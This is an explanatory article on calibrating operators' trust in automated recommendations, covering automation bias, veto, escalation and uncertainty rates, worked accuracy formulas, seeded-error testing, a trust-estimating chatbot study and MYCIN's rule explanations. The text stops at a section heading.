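# Calibrating operators' trust in automated recommendations with rule traces, stated reasons and escalation

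## Trust, reliance and what an operator is shown

Trust calibration means matching a person's trust in an automated system to its reliability. The subject grew out of research on industrial automation and early computer advisers. It now covers any setting where a person decides whether to follow a machine's recommendation, such as prescribing a drug, granting bail or letting a program change files on a computer. In one long-standing approach, designers use the screen to show the rules behind a recommendation, a reason in plain words, or a way to hand the case to somebody else. They hope this will help the person follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

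*Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* (Cancro, Pan and Foulds, 2022), a survey of the research, opens with a parole hearing. The examiner has read the inmate's file and thinks he should be released, but a system that processed the same record recommends refusal. She must decide what to do with that recommendation, and she alone is legally and ethically responsible for the decision.

The examiner is the operator, the person who receives a recommendation and can accept it, reject it or pass the case on. Rejecting it is a veto, which many studies call an override, and passing the case on is escalation. Her reliance on the system is what she does with its recommendation. If the system wrongly recommends holding an inmate who would have kept out of trouble, and she holds him, that is overreliance. If the recommendation to hold him is right and she frees him anyway, that is underreliance.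 Appropriate reliance means accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, stress that this takes discrimination, the ability to tell one from the other. An examiner who accepts everything from a very accurate system will mostly accept good advice, but without showing any discrimination.

### Matching trust to the machine

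In a 1987 passage quoted by Cancro and colleagues, the researcher Bonnie Muir wrote that a human supervisor must set "his trust to a level corresponding to" the machine's trustworthiness, and then use the machine accordingly. Trust here is a state of the person, while trustworthiness consists of properties of the system, such as competence and reliability. Meeting Muir's aim can therefore mean lowering trust as well as raising it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), where XAI stands for explainable AI, also distinguishes trust from trustworthiness in this way.

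*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the standard account of what happens when operators' trust does not match what the automation can do. It uses two terms from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is relying on automation where the assumptions behind it do not hold, and disuse is rejecting help that the automation could have given. Overtrust, meaning trust that exceeds what the system can do, may lead to misuse, while distrust may lead to disuse. Lee and See's examples of misuse include the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. Their example of disuse is paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers, which reduced the benefit of having them.

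Misuse has a well-studied psychological form, automation bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring software, reproduces the definition by Mosier and colleagues, who describe people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, the system misses something and so does the person. For example, the screen shows no warning about a recent assault, and the examiner misses the assault because she no longer reads the disciplinary record herself. In a commission error, the examiner follows a recommendation that the file in front of her contradicts.

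### Why trust and reliance come apart

Most of this literature uses "trust" to mean the operator's belief that the system will help in a situation of uncertainty and risk. Lee and See call it an attitude instead. On their account, narrower beliefs about the machine shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent this. An operator may trust a system but have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Raees and Papangelis note that a person can also think little of a system and have to rely on it anyway. An examiner with forty hearings to finish by Friday could be in this position.

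Researchers have blurred trust and reliance for decades. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, trace trust calibration to two papers from 1994. One defined it as a relation between users' reliance and the system's reliability, the other as a match between users' trust and the system's capability. The reviewers found no single agreed definition since. Kraus and colleagues (2019), in *The more you know*, treat the absence of misuse and disuse as the visible sign of calibrated trust. This is too simple given the obstacles that Lee and See list, because an operator in a hurry can judge a good system correctly and still not use it.

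### Average reliability and the case at hand

Suppose the parole system gave the right answer in 99 of 100 test cases. Cancro and colleagues point out that an examiner can't tell from this figure whether the system is wrong in the case before her, or whether this inmate resembles the people in the data the developers used to train and test it. If her trust exactly matches the system's average accuracy and she acts on every recommendation, she will accept about ten wrong ones over a thousand similar hearings, and her well-calibrated trust will not help her identify them.

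Lee and See provide three terms for describing the finer match between trust and capability. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. Trust has functional specificity when it differs between parts of a system. For example, the examiner might trust the software's summary of convictions but doubt its forecast of behaviour. Trust has temporal specificity when it follows changes from one moment or situation to the next. Displayed reasons are meant to help with this finer match, since a posted accuracy figure could be enough to match trust to the system's average capability.

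Researchers disagree about whether a single recommendation can be clearly correct or incorrect. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine two loan applications with identical details. The system gives both the same recommendation, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, it was appropriate to follow the system in one case and inappropriate in the other, though nobody could have told the applications apart. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance. They prefer a strategy-graded version, in which reliance is appropriate when the operator has grounds to expect the system to do better than she would.

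Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that calibration presupposes that somebody can know which outputs are correct, that the standard for judging them stays the same, and that the options are fixed in advance. All three assumptions are doubtful in parole decisions. If the examiner refuses release, nobody learns what the inmate would have done outside. Working with the system may change her view of how much risk is tolerable. She may also have better options than yes or no, such as adjourning, asking for a psychiatric report or releasing him on conditions. The strategy-graded definition has the same problem, because an expectation about who will do better needs a track record that someone has been able to score.

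Benk and Sokol would keep calibration but confine it to well-defined problems. That seems right, though a single decision can involve both well-defined and ill-defined questions. There is a definite answer to whether the system has read the inmate's record correctly, but there may not be one to whether he deserves another chance.

### Five things a screen can show

The word "explanation" covers displays that do quite different work. In the parole case the examiner might see any of these beside the recommendation to refuse:

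| Display | What the examiner sees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rule trace | The rules and facts the system used, in order: two revoked releases, no job offer, therefore refuse | Whether the rules are good ones and fit this inmate |
| Rationale | "Earlier releases ended in violations" | Whether the system reached its result that way |
| Confidence figure | "Refuse: 82%" | What the number measures |
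| Admission of uncertainty | "Too few comparable cases for a reliable recommendation" | What to do instead |
| Escalation option | A button that sends the file to a full panel | Whether the panel knows more than she does |

Cancro and colleagues group stated reasons and a system's actual internal rules under "logic rationale". Judging this design approach requires separate names for the two, because they differ in faithfulness, the degree to which a displayed reason reports what produced the output. A log of the rules that ran is faithful for the steps it records. MYCIN, a medical advice system from the 1970s, could display its rules in this way. A rationale states reasons for the operator's benefit, and those reasons may match how the system worked or only fit the result.

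Confidence also needs to be distinguished from uncertainty. Cancro and colleagues found that one study used "confidence" to mean a system's past performance, while another used it to mean how closely the present case matched the training data. The two can conflict, because a system may give a high confidence figure for a case unlike anything in its training data. In their view, the operator should then treat the figure as useless. Showing the system's uncertainty as well warns the operator when this happens. Their survey also lists other kinds of display, including similar past cases and the smallest change that would flip the result, such as a defendant being 29 instead of 26.

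Their scheme leaves out escalation, which is reasonable because escalation gives the operator something to do but no information. Escalation does loosen the fixed frame that Benk and Sokol object to, since the examiner no longer has to choose between the system's answer and her own.

### From a displayed reason to a corrected decision

In theory, showing reasons helps people catch a system's errors because they can compare the reasons with what they know. For example, the examiner reads that the system recommends refusal because two earlier releases ended in revocation. She remembers from the file that a court later reversed one of the revocations, so she rejects the recommendation. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) states most directly that to detect a model's errors, people must compare their own correct sense of the task with what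 the explanation reveals about the model.

This works only if the stated reason is faithful to how the system reached its decision. Otherwise she will check the wrong thing. If the system refused because of the inmate's home address but the screen cites revocations, she can look up both revocations, confirm that they are accurate and approve a decision that rests on neither. A well-written explanation may make this worse. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (2026) warns that fluency can raise an explanation's credibility even where the reasoning is weak.

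Fok and Weld think that, for a single decision, it is largely irrelevant whether a stated reason is faithful to how the system reached its answer, as long as the reason lets the person verify that answer. In their main example, a system reports that there is a way through a maze and draws it. The person can confirm the answer by following the line to the exit, however the system found the route. Whether this view holds elsewhere depends on what the operator can check. A parole examiner cannot verify a forecast of someone's conduct from the file, so she has to look for faults in how the system reached its recommendation, and for that she needs a true account of the process.

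Even an accurate explanation can mislead an operator. When a system makes a wrong recommendation for a plausible reason, nothing on the screen looks wrong. Fok and Weld observe that an operator may also reject a correct recommendation because she notices a flaw in the reasoning behind it.

Operators also need knowledge of their own to compare an explanation with. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) shows formally that, without knowledge specific to the task, people can learn from an explanation where a model draws the line between yes and no, but not where that line is wrong. They need to know which facts are relevant and how those facts affect the result. An examiner may know, for example, that a home address should not count, or that an inmate's advancing age should count in his favour when the system has counted it against him.

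The examiner must still be able to use that knowledge after she sees the recommendation. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) describe the danger of anchoring, in which someone who has seen a high risk score selectively notices evidence that agrees with it. The examiner may therefore lose her independent view before she uses it. One remedy they discuss is to withhold the system's output until the operator has made up her own mind.

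Spotting a mismatch takes time and attention, and operators usually have other work. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, describe complacency as arising when manual tasks compete with the automated one. Sterz and colleagues note that turning one's attention elsewhere is rational when a system performs well, and a long run without bad consequences can produce what Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". This is a problem for the whole approach, because the better the system gets, the less often operators catch an error by reading its reasons, and the less practice they have at finding anything wrong with them. A well-chosen reason can help by making the recommendation easier to check. Fok and Weld argue that the reason need not settle whether the recommendation is correct, so long as it reduces the effort of verification enough.

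Finally, the operator must be able to reject a recommendation. Sterz and colleagues call this causal power and distinguish it from "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the operator's input by default. *Don't blame me* (2026) also asks designers to ensure that operators have a meaningful choice and a real possibility of preventing a bad outcome. Having only a fraction of a second to override the system can also remove that power. Escalation helps an examiner who doubts the system but cannot show where it went wrong, as long as the panel has the time or knowledge she lacks.

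Formal authority may still not be enough. Sterz and colleagues add that an overseer must want to reduce the risk, and that her other duties can conflict with this, as when the manager responsible for hiring the best candidates must also check the hiring software for unfairness. If the examiner has to file a report only when she overrides the system, she may accept a recommendation she believes is wrong because she doubts that she could justify refusing it.

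## What veto, escalation and uncertainty-admission rates can measure

Many organisations have little besides logs, which they can use to count how often operators reject recommendations, how often operators escalate cases and how often the system reports uncertainty. These counts describe reliance, but judging whether it was appropriate also requires finding out which recommendations were wrong. An examiner who accepts a recommendation to avoid an extra report leaves the same log entry as one who checked the file and agreed.

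The arithmetic needs cases where we learn who was right, and with parole decisions we rarely do. Suppose instead that a system reads X-rays and recommends "fracture" or "no fracture", that a doctor makes the decision, and that later scans show in every case whether there was a fracture.

### Three fractions

| Rate | Numerator | Denominator | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto rate | Recommendations the operator rejects | Recommendations the operator decides on | Override rate |
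| Escalation rate | Cases passed to another person | All cases | Deferral rate, mainly when the system passes them on |
| Uncertainty-admission rate | Cases where the system reports that it does not know | All cases, or only those it cannot get right | Abstention rate |

Experiments often report the "agreement fraction", the share of final decisions that match the system's recommendation. In a yes-or-no task where the operator decides every case, the agreement fraction and the veto rate add up to 100%.

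A rate can change several-fold depending on its denominator. Suppose the system misreads 100 of 1,000 X-rays and flags its own uncertainty on 50, including 30 of the misread ones. Its uncertainty-admission rate is 5% over all X-rays and 30% over the ones it misreads. A hospital needs the 5% to plan how many second readers to hire, and the 30% to know what share of errors the flags cover. For the second purpose it also needs the number of flags on correct readings (20 of 900), because a system that flagged everything would cover 100% of its errors. If the system gives no answer when it is unsure, nobody can tell whether its answer would have been wrong, so testers have to make it answer anyway.

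### Four outcomes behind one veto rate

A recommendation can be right or wrong, and the doctor can accept or reject it. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, call the four combinations correct adherence, wrong overriding, correct overriding and wrong adherence. Suppose the system reads 900 of the 1,000 X-rays correctly, and Dr Adams and Dr Baker each review all of them and veto 100:

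| Outcome | Final decision | Dr Adams | Dr Baker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts a right recommendation | Right | 880 | 810 |
| Vetoes a right recommendation (underreliance) | Wrong | 20 | 90 |
| Vetoes a wrong recommendation | Right | 80 | 10 |
| Accepts a wrong recommendation (overreliance) | Wrong | 20 | 90 |

Both doctors have a veto rate of 10%, but Adams gets 96% of the final decisions right and Baker 82%. The system alone would get 90% right, so Adams improves on it and Baker does worse.

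A short formula connects these numbers. Let a be the system's accuracy, V the veto rate and q the share of vetoes that are justified, meaning that they reject a wrong recommendation. A final decision is correct if the doctor accepts a right recommendation or vetoes a wrong one. The first happens in a share a − V(1 − q) of cases, which is all the right recommendations minus those she vetoes. The second happens in a share Vq. Adding them gives

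accuracy = a − V(1 − q) + Vq = a + V(2q − 1).

For Adams this is 0.90 + 0.10 × (1.6 − 1) = 0.96, and for Baker it is 0.90 + 0.10 × (0.2 − 1) = 0.82.

The term in brackets is zero when q is one half. Operators therefore improve on a yes-or-no system only if more than half of their vetoes are justified, whatever the system's accuracy. With a system accuracy of 90% and a veto rate of 10%, final accuracy could be anything from 80% to 100%. Baker uses his veto as often as Adams does, but only one in ten of his vetoes is justified. Since one in ten of the system's recommendations is wrong, he would have done just as well by vetoing 100 X-rays at random.

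The formula assumes that rejecting a wrong answer leaves the right one, which is true only when there are two options. If a doctor chooses among several diagnoses and finds the right one after only half of her justified vetoes, more than two thirds of her vetoes must be justified for her to do better than the system.

Final accuracy can also be misleading. If Baker vetoed only 50 X-rays, still at random, his accuracy would rise from 82% to 86% even though he was no better at spotting errors. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that explanations can raise accuracy in this way, simply by making people accept more of a fairly accurate system's recommendations. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar result. Adding plain-language explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, but their effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right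 and wrong advice. The paper cautions against concluding that the explanations helped participants tell the two apart.

### Recording the operator's first judgment

The four outcomes don't show what the doctor would have decided alone. When Adams accepts the system's finding of a fracture, she may have reached the same diagnosis without it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have people decide once, see the advice and then decide again. They compute two measures, using only the cases where the first decision and the advice differ.

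Relative AI reliance is how often a person who starts out wrong switches to the right answer when the advice is right. Relative self-reliance is how often a person who starts out right keeps that answer when the advice is wrong. Both are 100% for an operator who always resolves these disagreements correctly.

Suppose Adams writes down her own reading first. Among the 900 X-rays that the system reads correctly, she is initially wrong about 100. She corrects 80 and keeps her mistake on 20, so her relative AI reliance is 80%. Among the 100 that the system misreads, she is initially right about 90. She keeps her reading on 80 and abandons it on 10, so her relative self-reliance is 80/90, or 89%. On the other 10, her initial reading is also wrong, and she accepts the system's recommendation.

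These numbers fit the vetoes in the table, and they split her 20 cases of overreliance in half. In 10 she gave up a correct reading because of the system, and in the other 10 she would have been wrong without it. Schemmer and colleagues consider this difference ethically important, but the veto log doesn't show it. Another doctor with the same vetoes might have been right at first about only 80 of the misread X-rays and kept all 80 of those readings, for a relative self-reliance of 100%.

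Counting only disagreements also changes the veto rate. Adams vetoes 10% of all recommendations but 53% of those she initially disagrees with (100 of 190). *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly defines reliance as the probability that the decision-maker follows the system when its recommendation differs from a human one. For Adams that is 47%. Like the ordinary veto rate, this measure combines good and bad choices. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which tests advice from language models, separates them by dividing the rate of relying on right advice by the rate of relying on wrong advice. Adams relies on right advice 80% of the time and on wrong advice 11% of the time, so her ratio is about 7. Someone who followed right and wrong advice equally often would have a ratio of 1.

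The two-step procedure only works if people judge the case before they see the recommendation. Schoeffer and colleagues note that many workplaces show the two together, so nobody makes an independent decision. Asking for one takes time, and people may then anchor on their first guess. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and found that 20 used the two-step procedure, so the laboratory evidence comes largely from an arrangement that many workplaces do not use. Twenty of the 22 relied on lay people or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated system instead of a real one.

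The same review found no agreed way of scoring the results. Ten studies looked only at whether people accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice, and ten used the two relative measures. The remaining two took what the reviewers call the dominance view, which is based on whether the technology's influence on the person did good or harm. These approaches can classify the same behaviour differently. Suppose a doctor starts with a wrong answer, receives wrong advice and then settles on the right answer. This counts as appropriate reliance under the first approach and "beneficial under-reliance" under the dominance view, while the relative measures leave it out. Raees and Papangelis want researchers to agree on standard measures and to stop treating agreement or switching rates as evidence of appropriate reliance. They add that all these measures suit tasks with a fixed right answer, which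 text generation with AI often lacks.

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, tested these ideas on data from four studies covering 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. Their influence index measures how much closer people move to the system after seeing its advice. It is the agreement between final decisions and the advice, corrected for chance, minus the same figure for first judgments. Final decisions matched the advice 71% of the time in a study of knee MRI scans and 72% in a study of spinal X-rays, but the influence index was about zero for the MRI scans and 0.27 for the X-rays. Most of the agreement on the MRI scans existed before the radiologists saw any advice.

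The X-ray result is only a rough estimate because it comes from seven orthopaedists reading 12 images each. For MRI, the paper reports a figure of about zero for the study as a whole but small positive values, from 0.03 to 0.18, for every subgroup it lists. The radiologists seem to have moved a little towards the system, though much less than the orthopaedists did.

Campagner and colleagues also compare harmful with helpful responses to advice. Their measure of self-anchoring divides the odds that a person keeps a wrong answer despite right advice by the odds that the person switches to the right answer. A value of 1 would mean that the two were equally common, and the value for the MRI scans was 6.94. The corresponding measure of automation bias, which compares giving in to wrong advice with resisting it, was only 0.02. These radiologists were right 79% of the time alone and the simulated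 system 80%, so they could have gained from its advice, but they mostly ignored it. Campagner and colleagues prefer such odds ratios to the relative measures partly because the ratios use every case. Relative self-reliance uses only cases where the person was right and the system wrong, and there may be so few of these that the margin of error is wide.

Their single score for appropriate reliance is harder to accept. When the doctor and the system are both initially right, the case counts as appropriate only if the doctor's confidence rises after seeing the advice. A correct radiologist who is already fully certain therefore can't be counted as relying appropriately. The MRI study's low score of 0.28 may partly reflect this rule.

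### Escalation and a changing mix of cases

So far the doctor has decided every case. Once she can pass cases on, the veto rate also depends on which cases remain. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 X-rays are blurred, and that the system's errors and Adams's vetoes divide as follows:

| | 800 clear X-rays | 200 blurred X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| System's wrong readings | 30 | 70 |
| Adams's justified vetoes | 20 | 60 |
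| Adams's unjustified vetoes | 5 | 15 |
| Adams's veto rate | 3% | 38% |

The hospital now sends every blurred X-ray to a senior radiologist. The escalation rate rises from zero to 20%, and Adams's veto rate drops from 10% to 3%. She treats each clear X-ray exactly as before, and 80% of her vetoes are still justified. A manager who saw only the drop in her veto rate might think that she had become complacent, or that the system had improved.

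You also can't tell from the escalation rate whether the new rule helps. Adams had been getting 175 of the 200 blurred X-rays right, so the rule improves accuracy only if the senior radiologist gets more than 175 of them right.

All the rates also change when the mix of cases changes. Suppose an ageing X-ray machine doubles the share of blurred images to 40%, while the system and Adams perform as before on each type of image. The system's accuracy falls from 90% to 84%. If Adams decides every case, her veto rate rises from 10% to 17% and her final accuracy falls from 96% to 94%. If the hospital escalates all blurred images, the escalation rate doubles. If 40 of the system's 50 uncertainty flags were on blurred images before the change, the share of all X-rays that it flags rises from 5% to about 9%. None of these changes comes from a change in anyone's trust. Reporting each rate separately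 for clear and blurred images would show the cause, provided that the hospital records which images are blurred.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes keeping the escalation rate of AI agents within a target band instead of making it as low as possible. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks such as issuing refunds or changing records, and the escalation rate here is the fraction of an agent's actions that the controlling software sends to a person for approval. If the rate is too low, consequential actions go ahead without review, and if it is too high, the requests exhaust reviewers, who may start approving without looking.

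The reasoning is sound, but the proposal is untested and gives no numbers for the band, which Tallam says should depend on the organisation's policy and the threats it faces. An agent could stay inside the band while escalating the wrong actions. Sending 200 clear X-rays to the senior radiologist would produce the same 20% escalation rate as sending the blurred ones. A rule that weighs the harm from an error against the effort of a review would at least identify which cases to send. The band is more useful for alerting managers, since a sudden move outside it means that the cases, the system or the people have changed.

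### Outcomes, review time, confidence and seeded errors

Later outcomes are the most direct way to find q, the share of justified vetoes. Without them, a high veto rate, such as the one for prescribing alerts, could mean poor alerts or careless doctors. But outcomes often come late, and sometimes they are available for only one kind of veto. When the parole examiner frees an inmate against the system's advice, the parole board can check her decision against his later conduct, but when she keeps him in prison against that advice, it can't observe how he would have behaved if released. If the board scored only the vetoes it could check, it could learn whether its examiners were too lenient but not whether they were too severe.

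Review time is known as soon as the operator responds. It is better at identifying recommendations that were accepted without a real check than at confirming that a check took place. A doctor who accepts a reading two seconds after it appears can't have examined the image carefully. A long review is weaker evidence, because she may have been on the telephone.

Evaluators can also break down operators' veto rates by the confidence figure that the system displays. Suppose the system shows 96% for clear X-rays and 65% for blurred ones, and both figures are accurate. Adams vetoes 3% of the first group and 38% of the second. Baker, if he vetoes at random, rejects about 10% of each. This comparison is an easy first test because it doesn't require the true diagnoses. But a doctor could pass it by vetoing every reading marked 65%. She would show an even larger difference between the groups, but would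 overturn 130 correct readings for every 70 wrong ones she caught. The breakdown therefore shows whether operators respond to the displayed figure, but not whether they recognise errors that the figure doesn't already indicate.

Seeding errors is a more direct test. The hospital places recommendations it knows to be wrong among the real ones and counts how many the doctor rejects. It does not have to wait for patient outcomes, because it already knows the right answers. If the doctor accepts a seeded error, the hospital must stop it before it reaches a patient. The hospital must also check how often the doctor rejects correct recommendations, because a doctor who rejected everything would catch every seeded error.

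The catch rate, h, is the share of wrong recommendations that the doctor vetoes. It differs from q, the share of her vetoes that fall on wrong recommendations. If the system's accuracy is a, the wrong recommendations she vetoes make up a share (1 − a)h of all cases. Dividing by the veto rate V gives q = (1 − a)h / V. With an accuracy of 90% and a veto rate of 10%, q and h happen to be equal because 1 − a equals V.

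This test needs many seeded errors. Suppose a doctor with that veto rate catches 12 of 20. The best estimate of her catch rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%. Putting both ends into the accuracy formula gives a final accuracy between about 88% and 96%. The system alone achieves 90%, so the test can't show whether her vetoes do more good than harm. Catching 120 of 200 would narrow the interval to about 53% to 67%, which is enough to conclude that her vetoes help.

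One doctor would have to read 20,000 real X-rays to see two hundred seeded errors at a rate of one per hundred. A higher rate would shorten the test, but it would also make errors more common than in normal work, and she might become more suspicious than usual. The test also assumes that the seeded errors are as hard to spot as the system's own. If the hospital makes them by reversing the readings of obvious fractures, the doctor will catch more of them than of the real mistakes. Pooling results from several doctors gives a better estimate for the department, but it can hide a doctor who catches almost nothing.

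### An attempt to estimate trust during use

Some designers want the system to detect misplaced trust while people are working, without waiting for outcomes or tests. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that tries to do this. It keeps one score between 0 and 1 for its own trustworthiness and another for the user's trust. If the user's score is higher by more than a set threshold, the software classifies this as over-trust and warns the user to check the output. If it is lower by more than the threshold, the software classifies this as under-trust and displays a reassurance. Fifteen people used it for hiring, financial or legal tasks, producing 144 logged steps. A hidden researcher planted faults in some answers and recorded them as evidence against the system.

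The first problem was that nothing showed the initial scores for trust and trustworthiness were comparable, although both used a scale from 0 to 1. The software took its initial trustworthiness score, 0.925, from the underlying language model's result on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The users' initial trust scores came from a questionnaire and averaged 0.658. All 15 sessions therefore began in "under-trust", although the participants described themselves as fairly willing to trust the chatbot.

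The thresholds failed for a similar reason. Ding and colleagues set the strictest threshold for legal tasks because they considered them the riskiest. When they recomputed the results from the logs, 103 of the 144 steps crossed the thresholds, but legal steps did so least often, at 64% compared with 82% for financial steps. The gaps between the two scores happened to be smaller in the legal sessions, which outweighed the stricter threshold.

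The users' trust scores also responded little to the planted faults. In 16 of 25 cases where the system's trustworthiness score dropped, the user's trust score did not change. People may have missed the faults, or the result may reflect how the software estimated trust, since about 85% of the weight in its updates went to whether the user accepted or rejected the answer. The trust score had the same main weakness as the veto rate, because a user who noticed a small fault but accepted the answer anyway would look much like one who noticed nothing.

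The remedies were also hard to judge. The standard warning left the trust score unchanged on 21 of the 26 over-trust steps where it appeared alone. Correcting the chatbot's answer narrowed the gap between trust and trustworthiness on all six over-trust steps where the researcher tried it, whereas adding an explanation did so on only one of four. But the software counted every correction as evidence of trustworthiness, so a correction raised the system's score and could close the gap without making the user any more careful.

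The study had 15 participants and a researcher chose when to intervene, so it tests the software more than its users, as Ding and colleagues say. For the next version, they want to base the initial score on performance on the task in question, or have the software wait until it has enough evidence before making a diagnosis. They also want to randomise the interventions and compare the trustworthiness score with faults whose presence and severity they know in advance.

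## MYCIN, a medical adviser that displayed its rules

MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s, is the classic example of a program that shows operators the rules behind its recommendations. It advised doctors on which antibiotics to give for blood infections and, later, meningitis. Doctors often have to treat these infections before the laboratory has identified the organism. MYCIN therefore asked the doctor questions about the patient, inferred which organisms were likely and recommended drugs and doses, leaving the doctor to decide what to prescribe.

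Edward Shortliffe first made MYCIN display its rules to help him find bugs, according to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history written from inside the project. He added a command called RULE, which printed, in programming code, the rule that MYCIN was working on. The team realised that the same display in English could help a doctor understand why MYCIN was asking a question. Randall Davis then turned RULE into a command called WHY and added another called HOW.

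### Moving up and down the chain of rules

MYCIN's medical knowledge consisted largely of if-then rules from specialists. Its programmers wrote the rules using about 60 building blocks, so the software could translate any rule into English.

MYCIN worked backwards from what it needed to find out. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules that draw conclusions about identity and tried each one. If a rule had a condition that MYCIN knew nothing about, settling that condition became a new goal, with its own rules to try. When it had no rule for a goal, it asked the doctor. It stored all this in a "history tree", which recorded each goal, the rules it had tried, and why any of them had failed. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, print part of the tree for one bacterium. A single branch looks like this:

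| Goal | Why MYCIN needed it | How MYCIN pursued it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the organism | To choose a treatment | Several rules, including Rule 003 |
| Category of the organism | Rule 003 uses it | Rule 037 |
| Whether the patient caught the infection in hospital | Rule 037 uses it | No rule available, so it asked the doctor |

Doctors typed WHY to move up this tree and HOW to move down it. In the published dialogue, MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. When the doctor types WHY instead of answering, MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category, and prints Rule 037. Three of the rule's conditions already hold: the organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), it is rod-shaped, and it can grow with or without oxygen. If the patient also did not catch the infection in hospital, there is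 "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*. The doctor can therefore see what depends on her answer before she gives it.

She types WHY again to move up another level, and MYCIN displays Rule 003, which uses the category to identify the organism. She then moves down by typing HOW 1.3 to ask how MYCIN established the condition about oxygen, and it cites Rule 027. When she types HOW 1.1 to ask about the staining test, MYCIN replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question she had answered.

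These replies could help a doctor catch some errors. If she had misread the laboratory report when answering the earlier question, "You said so" would lead her back to that answer. After the consultation she could also ask why MYCIN had ruled something out. In one example it had rejected streptococcus because the only relevant rule required a round organism and this one was a rod. A doctor who suspected that the laboratory had got the shape wrong would know to reconsider streptococcus.

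Finding such an error could take several commands, because each WHY normally displayed one rule. Doctors could add a number to the command to get a summary of several steps, but Wallis and Shortliffe report in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* that people seldom did.

### What the .8 meant

The .8 in Rule 037 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true). A rule's certainty factor expresses how strongly to believe its conclusion if all its conditions definitely hold. In the dialogue, one condition was in doubt, because Rule 027 had given a certainty of only .8 that the organism could grow with or without oxygen. The evidence for Enterobacteriaceae was therefore weaker than the .8 on the screen. Yet the reply to WHY listed the doubtful condition among the established facts, and the doctor learned of the doubt only by typing HOW 1.3.

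MYCIN combined certainty factors as evidence came in. In another example from Scott and colleagues, the doctor had already suggested *E. coli* with a certainty of .3. The combined certainty was .47 after one rule, .55 after a second and .74 after a third. MYCIN also gave two other organisms .7 and .4, and five more organisms smaller figures. The eight figures add up to about 2.5, whereas the probabilities of eight competing answers could add up to no more than 1.

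William Clancey, a member of the project, observed that the certainty factors in many rules mixed judgments of probability with judgments of harms and benefits. A specialist might give an organism a higher figure because it was common, or because missing it would be dangerous. A doctor who saw a certainty factor of .74 therefore had no reason to expect MYCIN to be right 74% of the time. Later researchers developed more rigorous ways to handle uncertainty. *The Promises and Perils of Modelling Medical Reasoning* (1999) describes MYCIN as a forerunner of one of them, causal probabilistic networks.

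### What doctors asked for

The MYCIN team assumed from early on that doctors would want explanations. In 1980 Shortliffe and Randy Teach, an educational psychologist, tested this with a questionnaire. Teach and Shortliffe, in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, report answers from 146 physicians. Of these, 85 had registered for a Stanford course on medical computing. The other 61 were among 149 Stanford faculty members and affiliated local doctors who received the questionnaire by post. They rated 15 statements about what a computer adviser should be able to do, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). These are seven of the 15:

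| The system should ... | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| Be portable and available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| Display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| Simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| Never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| Become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

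Explanation came first, but that doesn't show that doctors cared more about it than about accuracy. The two statements about errors were about "never" making one, and a doctor could dismiss that standard as unrealistic and still care a great deal about how often the system was wrong.

Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians "will reject a system that dogmatically offers advice", even an impressively accurate one. They were predicting whether physicians would rely on a system, but their survey measured only stated wishes and gave respondents no recommendations to accept or reject. A doctor who asks for explanations may not read them, or may follow the advice regardless of their content. The sample was also narrow, since almost all the respondents worked at or with a university hospital. Teach and Shortliffe acknowledge in a footnote that they can't generalise with certainty to the whole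 country, although they later write that they have no reason to expect a markedly different result from a national survey.

*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* lists five reasons for wanting a system to explain itself: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. The list does not include helping doctors recognise bad advice, though understanding the reasoning might enable them to do so. The chapter stresses that physicians are morally and legally responsible for what they do, so they must understand a recommendation and sometimes need persuading that it is appropriate.

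### A blinded test of the advice

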